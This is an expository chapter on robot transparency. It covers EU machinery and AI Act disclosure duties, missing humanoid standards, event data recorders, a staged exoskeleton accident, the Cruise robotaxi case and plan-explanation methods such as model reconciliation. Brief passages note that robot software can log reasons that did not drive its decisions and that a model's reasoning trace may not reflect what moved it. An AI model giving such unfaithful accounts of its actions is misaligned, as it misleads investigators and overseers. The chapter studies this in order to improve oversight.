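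HRI Value Compass' *Privacy*, a web page based on a literature review and focus groups, reports a similar wish for users to know what a robot can do, when it is monitoring them and what data it shares. This information matters differently at home and in public. The page also says that telling people more about a robot's inner workings may make it less effective where it depends on them confiding in it, and that passing on what a child has told a robot can damage the child's sense that the conversation was private. This is a reason to design such a robot to share less rather than to hide that it shares, because hiding it would leave the child wrongly believing the conversation was private.

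### What European machinery law makes the maker disclose

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will require makers to give some of these answers. It replaces a directive from 2006 and covers most factory, warehouse and hospital robots. It excludes motor vehicles that have their own approval rules, so it does not cover self-driving cars. It also excludes household appliances for domestic use if EU rules on electrical or radio equipment already cover them, so it probably does not cover most robot vacuum cleaners. It is less clear whether a humanoid that does housework is a household appliance. A buyer can find out what the maker thinks from the EU declaration of conformity, which lists the laws that the maker claims to have followed and must come with the machine or be available online.

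One requirement in the regulation closely resembles the roadmap's. It applies to machines with "intended fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, the maker must adapt such a machine to communicate its planned actions to operators comprehensibly, "such as what it is going to do and why". Knowing what the machine is going to do helps operators predict it, and knowing why helps them understand it.

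The duty is owed only to "operators", meaning the people who install, run, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine. It is one of several ergonomic principles for reducing their fatigue and stress. A visitor whom the robot might hit is an "exposed person" under the regulation, and this clause does not require the robot to tell her anything. The clause covers only planned actions, so a robot could comply without being able to explain what it has just done. The reasons it gives must be comprehensible, but the clause does not state that they must be true.

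It is also unclear which robots the duty covers. Intertek (2025), a testing company, points out that the regulation never explicitly defines "self-evolving behaviour", and that the term may cover much more than engineers assume. It could mean only robots that go on learning after delivery, or any robot whose behaviour comes from machine learning, even if it stops learning before delivery. The narrower reading would exempt many robots with learned policies, which are the hardest to understand without help. An assessor should ask the maker in writing which reading it has adopted and how the robot communicates its plans.

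European Union rules require machine makers to provide instructions that describe the intended use, warn against misuse that experience has shown might occur, list the risks that remain, and explain what to do after an accident or breakdown. For mobile robots that work without constant human control, the instructions must also describe the areas where the robot is meant to travel and work, and its danger zones. If non-professionals may operate the robot, the wording must suit their likely level of education. The maker may supply the instructions digitally but must keep them online for the machine's expected lifetime, and for at least ten years. Anyone who asks for a paper copy when buying the machine must receive one free within a month.

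Sales literature must not contradict the instructions on health and safety. An assessor can easily check this by comparing the brochure with the manual. For example, a brochure showing a robot handing a cup to a toddler would break this rule if the manual's instructions were to keep children two metres away. The rule does not cover a video that merely exaggerates how well the robot folds shirts.

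The regulation does not require a robot's instructions to state how often the robot fails to detect a person or drops what it is carrying. It does require noise figures in decibels, with their uncertainty, the measurement method and the machine's operating conditions during measurement. Instructions for lifting machinery must also include a test report where appropriate. If sensor data controls the safety-related operations of a sensor-driven or autonomous system, the maker must describe the system's capabilities and limitations, along with its data, testing and validation. This description goes into a technical file, which the maker keeps for the authorities and need not show to customers. A buyer can ask in the contract for the relevant part of the file and for failure rates reported with the same details as the noise figures.

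The regulation also covers remote supervisors of autonomous mobile machines. A supervisor may stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, but only while able to see its movement and working area, directly or through a device. The supervisor must receive complete and accurate information about what the machine is doing. Somebody who guides a robot's arms through a whole task does far more than this, so a maker who calls that person a supervisor has probably misdescribed the job. None of these rules requires anyone to tell the people around the robot that a human is watching through it.

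The machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely and make that information easily accessible at all times. An assessor can compare the software version on the robot with the one in the test report, and should treat a mismatch as missing evidence until the maker explains it. The instructions need only identify the product model, so a manual from 2027 may not match how the robot behaves in 2029. The regulation's category of "substantial modification" covers only changes that the maker did not foresee or plan, so it excludes planned updates, however much they alter the robot. Contracts should require the maker to reissue the instructions whenever an update changes what they describe.

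### What is left of the AI Act for robots

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, was going to add a second set of disclosure requirements. Its Article 13 covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, an online edition of the text, such a system must be transparent enough for deployers (the organisations that use it) to understand its outputs and use them appropriately, and it must come with clear and comprehensive instructions.

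In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties and removed most robots from their direct scope. It moved machinery to a part of the AI Act's product list where only a few articles apply, not including Article 13. The European Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's relevant requirements, including those on transparency, and apply by 2 August 2028.

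| Duty | Who gets the information | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: notice that one is dealing with an AI system | People who interact with it directly | 2 August 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation: instructions, and communication of planned actions | Users and operators | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act: information on systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as emotion recognition | Deployers | 2 December 2027 |
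| AI Act: information on high-risk AI in regulated products other than those under sectoral rules, such as machinery | Deployers | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery Regulation: new requirements for high-risk AI | Depends on the Commission's text | By 2 August 2028 |

The change has a sensible motive. According to EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, a manufacturer should no longer need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act for the same machine. The change itself causes no delay, because the postponed AI Act duties for products would not have applied before August 2028 either. But a hospital that buys a robot in 2027 cannot yet know what its maker will have to disclose a year later, so it would be wise to write the substance of Article 13 into the purchase contract.

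Some robots will come under Article 13 despite the exemption, which covers AI that is high-risk because it is a machine or part of one. The Act treats emotion recognition as high-risk because of what it does, so a care robot that reads patients' moods from their faces would need instructions for deployers from December 2027. Makers may also dispute whether a system is high-risk at all. The European Union's amendment limits the definition of a safety function to systems intended to prevent or reduce risks, and excludes those that serve only convenience or performance. However, a component still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, which seems to include the control policy that moves a heavy arm. The assessor should ask for the maker's classification and the reasoning behind it.

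Bystanders and patients depend on a different provision, Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's summary, providers must design AI systems so that people learn when they are interacting directly with one. Organisations that use emotion recognition or sort people by biometric features must tell the people exposed to these systems. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard adds that the notice must be clear, accessible and given no later than the first interaction or exposure. Another law firm, Stephenson Harwood, lists humanoid robots and companion devices as examples of systems that interact with people.

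This notice achieves less for robots than for chatbots. Most people can see that a robot is a machine, and no notice is necessary where the AI is obvious, according to a summary of the draft guidelines on Mondaq. The summary also describes an exemption for systems that collect data passively and cannot exchange information with anyone. Article 50 may therefore require no notice to pedestrians about a delivery robot that films a pavement without addressing anybody, although data protection law may still require one. With a remotely operated robot, people are likely to make the opposite mistake and believe they are alone with a machine when a human is watching them, and Article 50 imposes no duty to correct this.

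The July amendment also left it unclear whether a high-risk humanoid must come with a notice telling people that they are interacting with AI. For high-risk AI in machinery, Article 50 is in neither the short list of articles that still apply nor the provisions that the Commission must carry over into machinery law. Read literally, this could exempt a humanoid from the notice because it is dangerous enough to count as high-risk. The Commission may read it differently, and a robot's speech software might count as a separate system that still requires the notice. Until this is settled, buyers can require the notice themselves, together with a light or sound that shows when a remote human is connected.

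### Humanoid robots are ahead of their standards

Laws of this kind set goals, and makers usually show that they have met them by following technical standards, but the standards for humanoids are mostly missing. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a September news item, summarises a guide that examined five ISO texts on the safety of humanoid and legged mobile robots and found that none had been published. One of them, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial mobile robots that must actively keep their balance. It is the most likely to fit a humanoid walking through a factory, but it had no publication date. A new edition of ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, was awaiting final approval.

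The usual safety advice to cut the power may not work for a robot that has to balance. Cutting the power stops a wheeled cart, but a two-legged robot that loses power can fall on the person who pressed the button. A buyer should therefore ask what the robot does after an emergency stop, how far from it people should stand, and whether the maker has tested a fall with a load in its hands. A buyer learns little from the answer "It complies with all applicable standards", because that is true even of a robot to which no standard applies.

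The existing ISO 13482 dates from 2014 and covers personal care robots. Axelsson and colleagues observe that it does not appear to address psychological or emotional safety, which worried their participants more than physical injury did. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most of them also concentrate on physical safety, with less attention to cybersecurity, standards and social effects, and that key safety standards are adapting more slowly than the technology.

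In August 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft guideline for a national system of humanoid robot standards, open for comment until 23 September. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the ministry wants at least 100 key standards by 2028 and more than 200 companies applying them. The standards would cover capability testing, key technologies, applications, safety governance, ethical requirements and assessments of social impact. Factory humanoids would have to meet requirements on their capabilities and the environments they can handle.

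The common method for grading capabilities proposed in the draft would let a buyer compare robots from different makers, provided that the grades come with the test conditions. The proposed unique identifiers would make it easier to connect a particular robot with its test reports, updates and past failures. Xinhua's account mentions no duty to disclose remote operation or to tell bystanders what a robot records. The draft matters outside China too, because by the ministry's count Chinese companies have developed more than 400 humanoid models, over half the world's total. European buyers may well start to see Chinese capability grades on specification sheets. They should ask for the test report behind the grade, as they would for any other claim.

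## Recording what the robot did, for investigators

After an accident, an investigator has to find out what the robot actually did, but the maker's documents only describe how it should behave. The robot therefore needs an event data recorder, a device or program that keeps a time-stamped record of what it sensed, decided and did. Airlines began fitting similar devices, called flight recorders, to larger aircraft in 1958, and those in modern aircraft store more than 1,000 kinds of measurement, as Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) recount in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*.

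A log should contain the inputs, commands, motor signals, decisions and reasons that IEEE 7001 lists for investigators, as well as the resulting movements and the version of the software that was running. Many logs record only inputs and outputs.

### One collision, read three times

Suppose a hospital delivery robot knocks over a man on crutches. This invented log covers the last two and a half seconds.

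| Time | Inputs and outputs | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:11.0 | Object 2.4 m ahead; wheels at 0.8 m/s | Pass without slowing | Parked trolley, enough clearance |
| 14:02:12.0 | Object 1.5 m ahead; wheels at 0.8 m/s | Pass without slowing | Parked trolley, enough clearance |
| 14:02:13.0 | Object 0.5 m ahead; wheels at 0.8 m/s | Pass without slowing | Parked trolley, enough clearance |
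| 14:02:13.5 | Bumper pressed; brake on | Emergency stop | Contact |

An investigator can work out what happened from the inputs and outputs alone. The sensors detected something 2.5 seconds before the collision, and the robot kept its speed until it touched the man. The gap closed by 0.9 metres in one second and by 1 metre in the next, while the robot covered only 0.8 metres, so the object was moving towards it. But the investigator can't tell whether the program froze or registered the object and carried on.

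The recorded decisions show that the software was running and that it decided three times to pass without slowing. The investigator still can't tell whether the maker set the clearance too small or the software misclassified the man as something else.

The recorded reasons show that the software had mistakenly classed him as a parked trolley. A rule that made the robot slow down for people would not have applied, so the maker has to improve how the robot recognises people. The investigator can also check this reason against the inputs. A parked trolley doesn't move towards a robot, so a simple comparison of distances would have exposed the error before the collision.

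The log doesn't show why the software classified a man on crutches as a trolley, or whether he had noticed the robot. A program can also log a reason that did not affect its decision, and investigators need separate tests to detect this.

### The ethical black box

In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots should carry an equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which they called an ethical black box. They chose the word "ethical" because they considered it irresponsible to put social robots (those designed to interact with people) into use without one. In 2022, Winfield and colleagues published a draft open standard for the recorder, free for anyone to use. Data passes only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that a robot would break this principle if it consulted its own log to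 answer a user's "why" question.

The draft defines three types of record.

| Record | Main contents |
|---|---|
| Meta data (one record) | The robot's name and maker, the person responsible and how to reach them, and the recorder's version. Optional: the robot's version, serial number and operator |
| Data data (one record) | How many records the box holds, and the dates and times of the oldest and newest |
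| Robot data (many records) | The robot's clock time. Optional: motor commands and actual positions, battery level, touch, infrared and other sensor readings, sound clips, camera stills, text commands and replies, WiFi status, and a decision code with a reason |

One example in the draft is a log from a small wheeled robot with eight infrared sensors. Two of the sensors give higher readings than the rest, the wheels have turned by different amounts, and the decision field contains code 0020 with the reason "obstacle detected". A note explains that the robot was turning left to avoid something on its right. Each maker or operator chooses its own codes, so an investigator who has the log without the list of codes cannot read the decisions.

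By default, the recorder stores motor and short-range sensor data every two seconds, a camera picture every ten seconds, and commands whenever somebody gives them. A two-second interval is too long for a robot that moves among people. In the hospital example, the recorder would have stored only one or two entries of sensor and motor data during the whole approach.

When the box's memory is full, each new record replaces the oldest, so how long the data lasts depends on the size of the memory. If each picture takes up 307,200 bytes, as in one of the draft's examples, a single camera running all day produces at least 2.6 gigabytes, which would fill a small memory card in days. The draft describes no trigger that protects the records after a collision. A hospital that puts the robot back to work the same afternoon may therefore erase the evidence, so its staff should copy the log before anyone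 restarts the robot.

The draft has larger gaps too. Every field that describes the robot's behaviour is optional, so a box that stored only clock times and housekeeping data would comply. The single meta data record has room for one version number, so investigators cannot tell from a log spanning a software update which version was running when. Each record ends with a checksum, a short code computed from its contents. This type of checksum guards only against accidental damage, because anyone who altered a record on purpose could compute a new one.

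The draft also doesn't regulate who may read the log. A buyer should settle this in the contract, along with the fields, the recording rate and the retention period. The contract should name who may copy the data after an accident and require the maker to supply the decision codes. An injured person's lawyer should be able to get the relevant minutes of the log without depending on the maker's goodwill.

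### What witnesses added in a staged accident

RoboTIPS, a British research programme, tested the ethical black box by staging accidents with real robots and volunteers. *Robot Accident Investigation*, a 2020 paper from the programme, announced three, involving an assisted-living robot, a toy robot and an automated vehicle. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a later one, in which a person wore an exoskeleton, a powered frame, to lift boxes. The exoskeleton's recorder took twelve readings a second from the wearer's arm muscles and the machine's elbow joints.

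In the story, which volunteers acted out in February 2024, a warehouse worker called Paul quarrels with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Mike says Paul pushed him, and Paul denies it. Paul ignores advice to take a break and keeps lifting boxes alone, and one falls on his face. Colleagues find him unconscious. Two investigators, who knew only what type of robot was involved, then inspected the scene, interviewed everyone and read the log.

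Investigators used the log to identify the cause of the more serious accident. All the readings dropped to zero when Paul fell, so they concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power and frozen under load. They were right, as the organisers had planned the power cut. Winfield and colleagues call this evidence unambiguous, but they also report that the investigators wanted the log to include a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is on and working. Without one, a row of zeros could equally come from a broken recorder. Testimony also pointed to a power loss. Paul remembered that the device had stopped responding, and the paramedic could not move Paul's arm because the exoskeleton was so stiff.

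Only witnesses could tell investigators about the quarrel, the manager's advice and Paul's decision to work without a supervisor. Nobody could establish whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log showed no arm movement at the time, which is weak evidence that he didn't, but a fault had stopped it from recording the muscle sensors. The log also covered only the elbows, so a shove with stiff arms might have barely shown up in the position readings.

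The investigators said afterwards that they should have read the log before the interviews, because they would have asked more pointed questions. They also thought reading it first could be dangerous, since a log is persuasive but records only part of what happened. They had trouble interpreting the data without an exoskeleton specialist, and asked for software that could plot it or play it back. These findings come from one accident staged by the people who developed the recorder, and no second team tried to solve the case without the log. They are therefore weak evidence of how much recorders help, though they are good evidence of what to improve in a recorder.

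### Legal duties to record

The European Union's Machinery Regulation will require some recording from January 2027. Control systems must log interventions in the machine and the versions of safety software uploaded after the sale, for five years after each upload. This fills the gap in the ethical black box draft. Machines with "self-evolving" behaviour must also be able to record data on how their software-based safety systems reach decisions, and that data must remain available for a year.

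Both duties are narrower than an investigator would like. The second covers the safety system's decisions, such as whether to stop for a person, and may leave out why the robot was heading for that person. It also depends on the undefined term "self-evolving". Above all, the data serves only to show a national authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine meets the regulation, and neither duty gives an injured visitor the right to see it.

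New cars in the European Union must have an event data recorder that stores speed, braking and similar data from the seconds around a crash. UN Regulation No. 157 also requires automated lane keeping systems to record when they switched on or off, prompted the driver to take over or began an emergency manoeuvre. Investigators can tell from these entries whether a human or the software was driving, but not why the software did what it did.

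Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. Companies submit a form with a written account, so what NHTSA first learns depends on what they choose to write.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a woman in San Francisco and dragged her along the street. In January 2024, Cruise (2024) filed two investigation reports with the California Public Utilities Commission: a redacted technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent and a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on what the company had told officials. Exponent used the car's records to time the events to fractions of a second.

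| Seconds from the taxi's first contact with her | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | A Nissan with a human driver hits the woman, who is crossing against the signal in the next lane |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The taxi begins to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at about 30 km/h |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again in order to pull over |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop |
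| 8.8 | It comes to rest, having dragged her about six metres |

The video showed that the taxi had dragged her, but to explain why, investigators needed to know what the software had decided and for what reasons. The software classed the impact as a side collision and ordered the taxi to pull over. It would have ordered an emergency stop after a frontal impact. Just before contact, the laser sensors that help to locate objects detected little of the woman except a raised leg. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop, but the software did not accept the spot because of an error in its map. The taxi finally stopped because of the wheels, and the software had not recognised that a person was underneath.

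Exponent judged that a human driver would probably have hit her too, but that an attentive one would have noticed the impact and not driven on. The first stop lasted about a twentieth of a second, so a recorder that took a reading every two seconds would have had roughly a one in forty chance of capturing it.

The company had this evidence quickly. A 45-second video from nine cameras was ready at 2:14 the next morning, but the system didn't notify staff until 6:28. By 3:45, an engineer had already worked out from other data that the taxi had probably moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees, including senior leaders, knew about the dragging before that day's meetings with officials.

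At the meeting with NHTSA that morning, Cruise staff planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". The internet connection kept failing, the regulators did not see the whole video clearly, and nobody mentioned the dragging. Notes from the preparatory meeting show that a company lawyer had called the dragging the "biggest issue". Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m. and an hour later filed a written report that omitted the dragging. NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024 notes that the form called for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A paralegal filed the ten-day report without review, and it also omitted the dragging. The first report to mention the dragging was the one of 3 November.

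Accounts still differ on how much of the video California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) saw. According to the DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video ended when the taxi first stopped, and the department learned of the taxi's later movement from another agency. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had played the full video or tried to, but a forensic review could not establish which file the department had been shown. A company can prevent such a dispute by sending the complete file before the meeting, with a written summary that includes the worst facts. Hours after senior staff knew that the taxi had moved again, Cruise staff were still telling journalists that it had stopped immediately after the impact.

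The California DMV suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October for the taxi's behaviour and for withholding information. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars to update the software (Fortune, 2024). Its chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs, and the company laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). SFist (2024) put the woman's reported settlement at between $8 million and $12 million, and the state utilities commission's fine at $112,500. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty and required regular reports on software updates, traffic violations and safety measures. Cruise also reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them.

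The law firm Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone at Cruise had meant to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude. But the firm was working for Cruise and General Motors and interviewed no regulators, and its finding deserves less weight than what Cruise later admitted. In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. It agreed to pay $500,000 in return for a deferred prosecution, as the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

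### What US companies must report now

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 2025, gives companies five days to file a first report on a serious crash, whereas Cruise had one day. Companies must file this report if an automated driving or driver-assistance system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an air bag or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For vehicles that drive themselves, a crash also counts if a vehicle was towed away, and companies report lesser crashes monthly, generally if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can cost companies up to $27,874 per violation per day. The order covers only vehicles made mainly for public roads, so it does not apply to a hospital robot that knocks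 a patient over.

NHTSA publishes most of what it receives, but companies may ask it to keep three items confidential: the name of the system version, whether the vehicle was within its operating conditions, and the narrative. An investigator would want all three, and the narrative is where Cruise left out the dragging. *CR Comments to NHTSA on SGO Extension* (2026), from the American organisation Consumer Reports, supports continuing the reports but objects that makers can redact details critical to understanding a crash. NHTSA can refuse a request for confidentiality, and it reads the full text either way. But outside researchers, who might notice the same failure at two companies, may find the narrative redacted.

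A crash in January 2026 shows how much outsiders still depend on the maker. A Waymo robotaxi hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, and NHTSA opened an investigation. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. An investigator can check the first two speeds against the car's log, but no log can confirm the third, because it comes from a model of human drivers.

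### Where the log of a learned policy runs out

Exponent could name a cause in the Cruise case because the software had a definite response for each type of collision. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, a 2017 paper, suggests that a record of internal states would let an investigator discover "exactly why" a robot made a wrong decision. This suggestion relies on a similar structure, since the paper's robot has an "ethical governor", a component that reasons through a sequence of states that a recorder can store.

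A learned policy that consists of a single neural network has no such sequence of readable steps. The recorder can store the images, the commands and the network's internal values, but the internal values have no labels such as "trolley" or "person". In the hospital log, the reason column would be empty, and the decision column would only repeat the motor commands. Some VLAs write a reasoning trace before they act, which could go into the reason column. An investigator could tell from that entry that the model produced those words, but not whether they influenced the movement.

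A good log at least lets an investigator run the policy again. If the recorder has kept every image, joint reading and instruction that the policy received, she can feed them to a copy and see whether it repeats the mistake. She can then change one thing at a time, for example by removing the crutches from the picture. A still every ten seconds is useless for this if the policy processes several images a second. The investigator also needs the exact weights that were in the robot at the time and any random numbers the software used. A buyer should therefore ask the maker to archive every version it installs. If the robot keeps learning after delivery, the archived version is no longer the one that acted, so the robot has to save its own weights at regular intervals.

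## Producing an answer to "why did you do that?"

A log contains the material for an explanation, but a person or program still has to select the few entries that answer the question. *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (Sakai and Nagai, 2021) describes a hypothetical user who asks a robot for a cold fizzy drink and sees it go to the pantry instead of the refrigerator. If the user asks "why?" and means "how come?", the answer may be that the user's brother drank the cold one that morning. If the user means "what for?", the answer may be that the user will then have a cold drink to take out later.

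People who ask why usually have an alternative in mind, here the refrigerator. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021), 15 people watched videos of three computer-generated plans and asked 168 questions, 157 of which began with "why". The researchers classified about 90% as having the form "why A rather than B?". In the largest group, 75 questions, B was leaving A out, so the alternative does not always narrow the question much. An answer to such a question is called a contrastive explanation. It can be short because it leaves out everything A and B have in common.

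### Tracing an action back to its trigger

If a robot follows fixed rules, its software only has to log which rule applied. When a warehouse cart stops, the software can replace "rule 7" with a prewritten sentence such as "I stopped because something was less than a metre away". A worker learns from this what triggered the stop, but can find out why the engineer chose a metre only from the maker's documents.

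Many robots use a behaviour tree, a branching diagram of conditions and actions that the software runs through repeatedly. A "sequence" in the tree runs its branches from left to right until one fails, while a "fallback" runs its branches in the same order until one succeeds. Suppose a hospital cleaning robot has a fallback with two branches. The first is a sequence, "check that the room is empty, then mop", and the second is "go to the next room". The robot skips room 12, and a nurse asks why it didn't mop.

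Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025), in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, automate the answer in four steps:

1. While the robot works, the software records every change in its stored values and the result of each condition and action.
2. It builds a graph of causes. The tree supplies some of the links, for example that mopping starts only if the check succeeds. Developers supply others, such as which values the check reads.
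3. When somebody asks "why A and not B?", the software restores the values from that moment.
4. It changes one earlier value at a time, recalculates what the robot would have done, and keeps every change that turns A into B. If no single change works, it tries two at once, then three, up to a set limit.

Changing "person detected" from yes to no for room 12 makes the robot mop. The nurse learns that the robot skipped the room because it detected a person, and would have mopped it otherwise.

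Love and colleagues tested this on randomly generated trees by changing one starting value and asking about the first difference in behaviour. Behaviour differed in 687 of 1,800 comparisons, and the explanations included the changed value every time. They got the same perfect result with a simulated social robot that runs memory exercises and has a 33-node tree, and no search took longer than 1.3 seconds. But a search returned up to 37 explanations, and a caregiver could hardly use a list that long. The researchers had also written both the simulated user and the graph of causes, so the two matched. On a real ward, developers have to work out what affects what, and the search can't find a cause if they leave out the link to it. The method also assumes that the same inputs always produce the same action.

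Belief-desire-intention programs are organised around goals. They hold beliefs (stored statements about the world), goals and ready-made plans, and when an event occurs, they look for a plan that fits (*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, 2025). *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) reviews an early way of explaining what these programs do. The program logs its beliefs, goals and actions, and when someone asks about an action, it searches the log for the beliefs and goals behind it. This works because the program stores its reasons as symbols that people can read.

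A newer version also handles contrastive questions. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, uses the example of a program that can get coffee from the staff kitchen, from a colleague called Ann or from a shop. It fetches its own staff card and goes to the kitchen. Asked why it fetched the card, it works upwards from that action through the tree of goals and collects six items:

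- its goal was to get kitchen coffee;
- it had a card of its own;
- a staff card was available;
- Ann was not in her office;
- it prefers its own card to a colleague's;
- it prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If someone asks why the robot took its own card instead of a colleague's, the answer is only that it had one and prefers using it. The other four items in the full explanation would have been the same with either card. Winikoff generated 1,000 random goal trees and found that the median length of such contrastive explanations hardly increased once the full explanations had more than ten items.

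The shorter answer can leave out information the person needs if the program has to guess which alternative they have in mind. In one of Winikoff's scenarios, a robot explained why it turned a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, so it never mentioned that the pancake was ready to turn. Participants preferred the full explanation, possibly because tossing had not occurred to them. A designer can avoid this problem by letting people name the alternative.

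All these methods can use only what the software has stored. In the hospital collision described earlier, a trace would lead back to the parked trolley, but it could not show why a neural network had detected one.

### Making a planner try the alternative

A planner's choice often has no single trigger. The planner picked one route because the others scored worse, so an explanation has to include those alternatives. Krarup and colleagues do this in four stages. The user asks why the plan has A rather than B. The software turns B into a constraint, adds it to a copy of the planning problem, and has the same planner solve it. The user can then compare the two plans and ask again.

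Suppose the nurse asks why the cleaning robot does ward 3 before ward 1. The software adds the constraint "ward 1 first" and plans again. The new plan takes 52 minutes instead of 44 because the robot has to cross the building twice. If ward 1 is closed until noon and the robot must finish by eleven, the planner finds no plan that starts with ward 1, which explains the original order. Sometimes the new plan is better than the original, because many planners settle for a reasonably good plan and the nurse may know something useful about the building.

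This method needs the planner, the planning problem as it stood at the time, and a shared vocabulary, since the software can't add a constraint about "the quiet ward" if its map only has numbers. An investigator who reruns the planner with today's map may get an answer about a different problem. Krarup and colleagues also point out that the method does not explain how the planner searches. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) adds that finding one worse plan containing B does not show that every plan with B is worse. It does show this if the planner is guaranteed to find the best plan, so the maker should state whether it is.

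### Correcting the person's picture of the robot

If a nurse thinks a door is open and the robot's model has it closed, a numerical comparison of routes won't persuade her and will only make the robot look foolish. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, called explanations that rely only on the robot's model a "soliloquy". They proposed model reconciliation instead, in which the software looks for corrections to the person's understanding of the robot and its task that make the plan look right.

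Sreedharan and colleagues define this formally. In simplified notation:

- R is the robot's model: the starting facts, the goal, and what each action requires, changes and costs.
- H is what the person thinks R contains.
- P is the robot's plan, the cheapest one in R.
- cost(P, M) is what the plan costs according to a model M, and best(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan in M.

An explanation is a set of corrections E, each of which brings H closer to R, such that

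cost(P, H + E) = best(H + E)

In other words, once the person has accepted the corrections, she can't think of a better plan. The smallest set of corrections that achieves this is called a "minimally complete" explanation. To find it, the software starts from H and tries single corrections, then pairs, and so on, each time running a planner to check whether a better plan remains.

In a small example, the cleaning robot has to get from its storeroom to ward B and takes the long 60-metre corridor. The nurse knows of a 20-metre route through a fire door and a 40-metre route through the day room. She doesn't know that the door is locked or that stacked chairs block the day room. She also wrongly thinks the robot charges its battery in the basement.

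| Corrections | Through the door | Through the day room | Long corridor | Is the long corridor best? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 m | 40 m | 60 m | No |
| The door is locked | Impossible | 40 m | 60 m | No |
| Chairs block the day room | 20 m | Impossible | 60 m | No |
| Both | Impossible | Impossible | 60 m | Yes |

"The door is locked" is true but not enough, because the nurse would then expect the robot to go through the day room. The minimally complete explanation contains both corrections. It leaves out the battery, which has no effect on the route. If she had asked only "why not through the door?", "the door is locked" would have been enough.

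Later information can undo a minimal explanation. If the nurse learns of a 50-metre path across the courtyard, the long corridor will look wrong to her again until somebody mentions that the path has a step the robot can't climb. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore define a second type, the "monotonic" explanation, which no further correction can undo. Here it would have three items: the door, the chairs and the robot's inability to climb steps. Telling her every difference between H and R would also work, but in a real hospital there could be hundreds.

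The main difficulty is that the robot has to know H. The basic method assumes that the robot knows the person's picture exactly and that she would always find the best plan within it. Sreedharan and colleagues relax the first assumption by marking the items the robot is unsure about. Ten such items give 1,024 possible pictures, and the software either looks for one set of corrections that works for all of them or asks questions to narrow them down. For the nurse, one question about the fire door might be enough. There may also be more than one smallest explanation. The survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users value some of these more than others, even when they are equivalent in theory.

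Some evidence suggests that people explain plans in a similar way. In a follow-up experiment to the original proposal, reported in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), participants explained 12 plans to a teammate by marking corrections on the teammate's map, which differed from their own. According to Sreedharan and colleagues, when participants had to give as little information as possible, most of their explanations were minimally complete. But the instructions already asked them to make the plan correct and optimal on the teammate's map, which is close to the definition of the method. Participants could also see both maps, whereas a robot cannot directly observe what a nurse believes.

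The software corrects only the person's beliefs, never the robot's map. If a porter unlocked a door an hour ago and the map still shows it as locked, the software will wrongly correct a nurse who knows it is open. Its explanation is faithful, because it gives the real reason for the robot's detour, but it is wrong about the door. Staff therefore need a way to correct the robot.

### Explaining a learned policy from outside and inside

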